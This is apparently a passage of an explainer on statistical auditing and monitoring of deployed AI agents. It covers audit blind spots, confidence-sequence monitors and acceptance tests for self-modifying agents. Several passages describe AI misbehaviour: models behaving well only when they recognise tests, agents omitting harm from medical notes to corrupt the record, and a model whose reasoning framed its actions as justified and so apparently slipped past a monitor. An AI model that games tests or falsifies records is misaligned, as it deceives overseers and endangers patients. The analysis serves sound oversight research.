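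Longer tests before release would catch some of this harm earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic gave another model, Mythos Preview, a 24-hour alignment review before wider use inside the company. The most worrying behaviour appeared only in the monitored use that followed.

Putting an upper bound on the incident rate requires a different kind of search, such as a thorough check of randomly chosen transcripts. If reviewers checked 3,000 this way and found no incident, the rule of three would put the rate below 0.1%. In 481 million transcripts, that would still allow up to 481,000 incidents.

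### Safe and harmful deployments with the same audit

An auditor who misses nothing in the record may still be unable to tell a safe update from a harmful one. *Post-Audit Mirage* (Behera and Payal, 2026) gives an example in which a hospital wants to let on-call clinicians export patient records with temporary passes. The audit shows approved requests, completed tasks and no violations. In one version of the example, every pass expires before the next shift. In the other, a separate program renews some of the passes, and a later change sends more records from a small group of patients through them. The audit covers neither the renewal program nor the later change, so its results are the same in both versions.

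Their theorem applies the two-worlds argument to approval decisions. Suppose an approval rule sees the same record in a safe world and in a harmful one. It approves the update with probability $p$, blocks it with probability $q$ and abstains with probability $r$, and these probabilities are the same in both worlds. Approval is wrong in the harmful world and blocking is wrong in the safe one. Since $p+q=1-r$, the larger of the two error probabilities satisfies

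$$\max(p,q)\ge\frac{1-r}{2}.$$

A rule that abstains 20% of the time is therefore wrong at least 40% of the time in one of the worlds. Only a rule that always abstains avoids this kind of error.

Behera and Payal built 272 such pairs of simulated deployments, covering access rules, scheduling and shared servers. The two deployments in each pair had identical audit records over 50 rounds of updates. They tested nine approval rules on the pairs, some simple and some based on sequential statistics, and every rule made the same decisions for both deployments in every pair. The theorem guarantees this result, so the experiment confirms that no hidden information leaked into the records. It doesn't show how often real deployments come in such pairs. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could create such a pair, because its test record would match that of a model that always behaves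 well.

Outcomes from after the update can break the tie. Behera and Payal's monitor keeps a confidence sequence for the harm rate in each group of people. It approves the update when the upper limit for every group is at most 15%, blocks it when the lower limit for any group is above 15%, and otherwise stays undecided. With 20,000 outcomes per deployment, it gave the right answer in at least 16 of 20 simulated samples for each of the 272 safe and 272 harmful deployments, which was the paper's standard for a correct classification.

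The monitor detected harm sooner than it could confirm safety. After 50 outcomes it had blocked 37% of the harmful deployments, but it approved none of the safe ones until it had data on 1,000 to 2,500 outcomes. A harm rate far above the limit shows up quickly, but the monitor can't approve an update until it has enough data on the rarest group.

Behera and Payal then varied the difficulty across 18 settings. The harm rate was 2.5, 5 or 10 percentage points from the limit, the affected group made up 2%, 10% or 50% of cases, and the monitor received all or half of the outcomes. Only four settings met the researchers' standard of reliability within 20,000 cases, and about 70% of all runs ended undecided.

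The formula for the monitor's margin of error shows why. With $G$ groups and $n$ outcomes from the group in question, the margin at 95% confidence is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln\!\big(2Gn(n+1)/0.05\big)}{2n}}.$$

Suppose the smaller of two groups makes up 2% of cases. Out of 20,000 cases, 400 come from that group, and the margin is 14 percentage points. Even a group with no recorded harm would barely pass. To reduce the margin to five points, the monitor would need about 4,200 outcomes from the smaller group, which means about 210,000 cases in total.

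Unlimited data would reveal the harm rate in these settings, so the problem is a loose bound. A tighter confidence sequence, based on bets like those described earlier, succeeded in nine of the 18 settings. An ordinary interval succeeded in 12, but it is valid only if the data are checked once, at a sample size chosen beforehand. All three methods assume that the harm rate stays stable, that missing outcomes are unrelated to harm, and that somebody has listed every group that matters. If the people an update harms stop reporting, collecting more outcomes of the same kind won't help.

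### Acceptance tests for agents that change themselves

Some agents rewrite their own instructions or code, and each change needs this kind of decision. Two papers from 2026, Shawn's *PACE* and Sengupta's *Self-evolving agents with anytime-valid certificates*, apply anytime-valid statistics to such agents. These statistics remain valid whenever the tester stops. Behera and Payal write that PACE, whose subtitle mentions acceptance tests, tests candidate versions in sequence and that Sengupta's system composes controllers.

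The betting method applied to the Utah refills also gives a rule for accepting new versions. Suppose a tester wants to accept a new version only if its harm rate is below 5%. If the rule is to accept a version after 59 harmless trials in a row, one with a harm rate of 5% or more has at most a 5% chance of being accepted.

An agent that keeps proposing changes gets many such chances. If 100 unacceptable versions each have a 5% chance of passing, at least one will almost certainly pass. The tester can keep the total chance of this within 5% by allowing the $k$th version an error probability of $0.05/(k(k+1))$, because these allowances never add up to more than 5%. The first version then needs 72 harmless trials in a row and the hundredth needs 239, a modest increase for a guarantee that covers any number of changes.

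However, the guarantee covers only harm in tests, and a version that recognises tests can behave better in them than in use. Suppose a version causes harm in 20% of real tasks, but recognises 95% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Its harm rate in tests is 1%, and it has a 48% chance of passing 72 trials in a row. Without test recognition, its chance would be about one in ten million. An agent that keeps whichever changes pass would therefore tend to accumulate changes that help it recognise tests, even if it was not designed to.

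### Recorded harm and real harm

All these methods need an accurate record of harm, but an agent may be able to alter the record. Bengio and colleagues analyse this problem with two theories, one that predicts the harm that occurs and one that predicts the harm that the record will show. While the record is accurate, the theories make identical predictions, so even a million correctly recorded patients would not change the hospital's relative odds for the two theories.

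Suppose the hospital's program leaves a bleed out of the notes it drafts. Under the real-harm theory, there was a 90% chance that the notes would show harm. Under the recorded-harm theory, which allows for the omission, the chance was 10%. The notes show no harm, so the odds on the real-harm theory fall by a factor of nine, and its probability drops from 50% to 10%. After four such omissions, its probability is 0.015%. A single observation could still favour the real-harm theory by chance, but once recording has failed, its probability falls on average, because the record now follows the probabilities given by the recorded-harm theory.

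A guardrail based on the credible set can still prevent the first omission. If $\alpha$ is small enough, both theories are very likely to be in the set as long as the record is accurate, and the guardrail uses the more alarming of their predictions. It will therefore block tampering with the notes if the real-harm theory counts that as harm. With $\alpha$ at 0.0004, four successful omissions would push that theory out of the set, and the guardrail could then allow the fifth. An agent that causes ordinary harm by mistake gets a correct data point to learn from, but tampering gives it a false one, so it has to avoid tampering even once.

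This problem also affects the monitors that companies use, though less severely. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed one of the earlier incidents involving Mythos 5, because the model's written reasoning presented its actions as justified. A second source of evidence helps in both cases. If nurses phone the patients after 90 days and the program has no access to their answers, the two theories predict different answers, so the data can again support the one that describes real harm.
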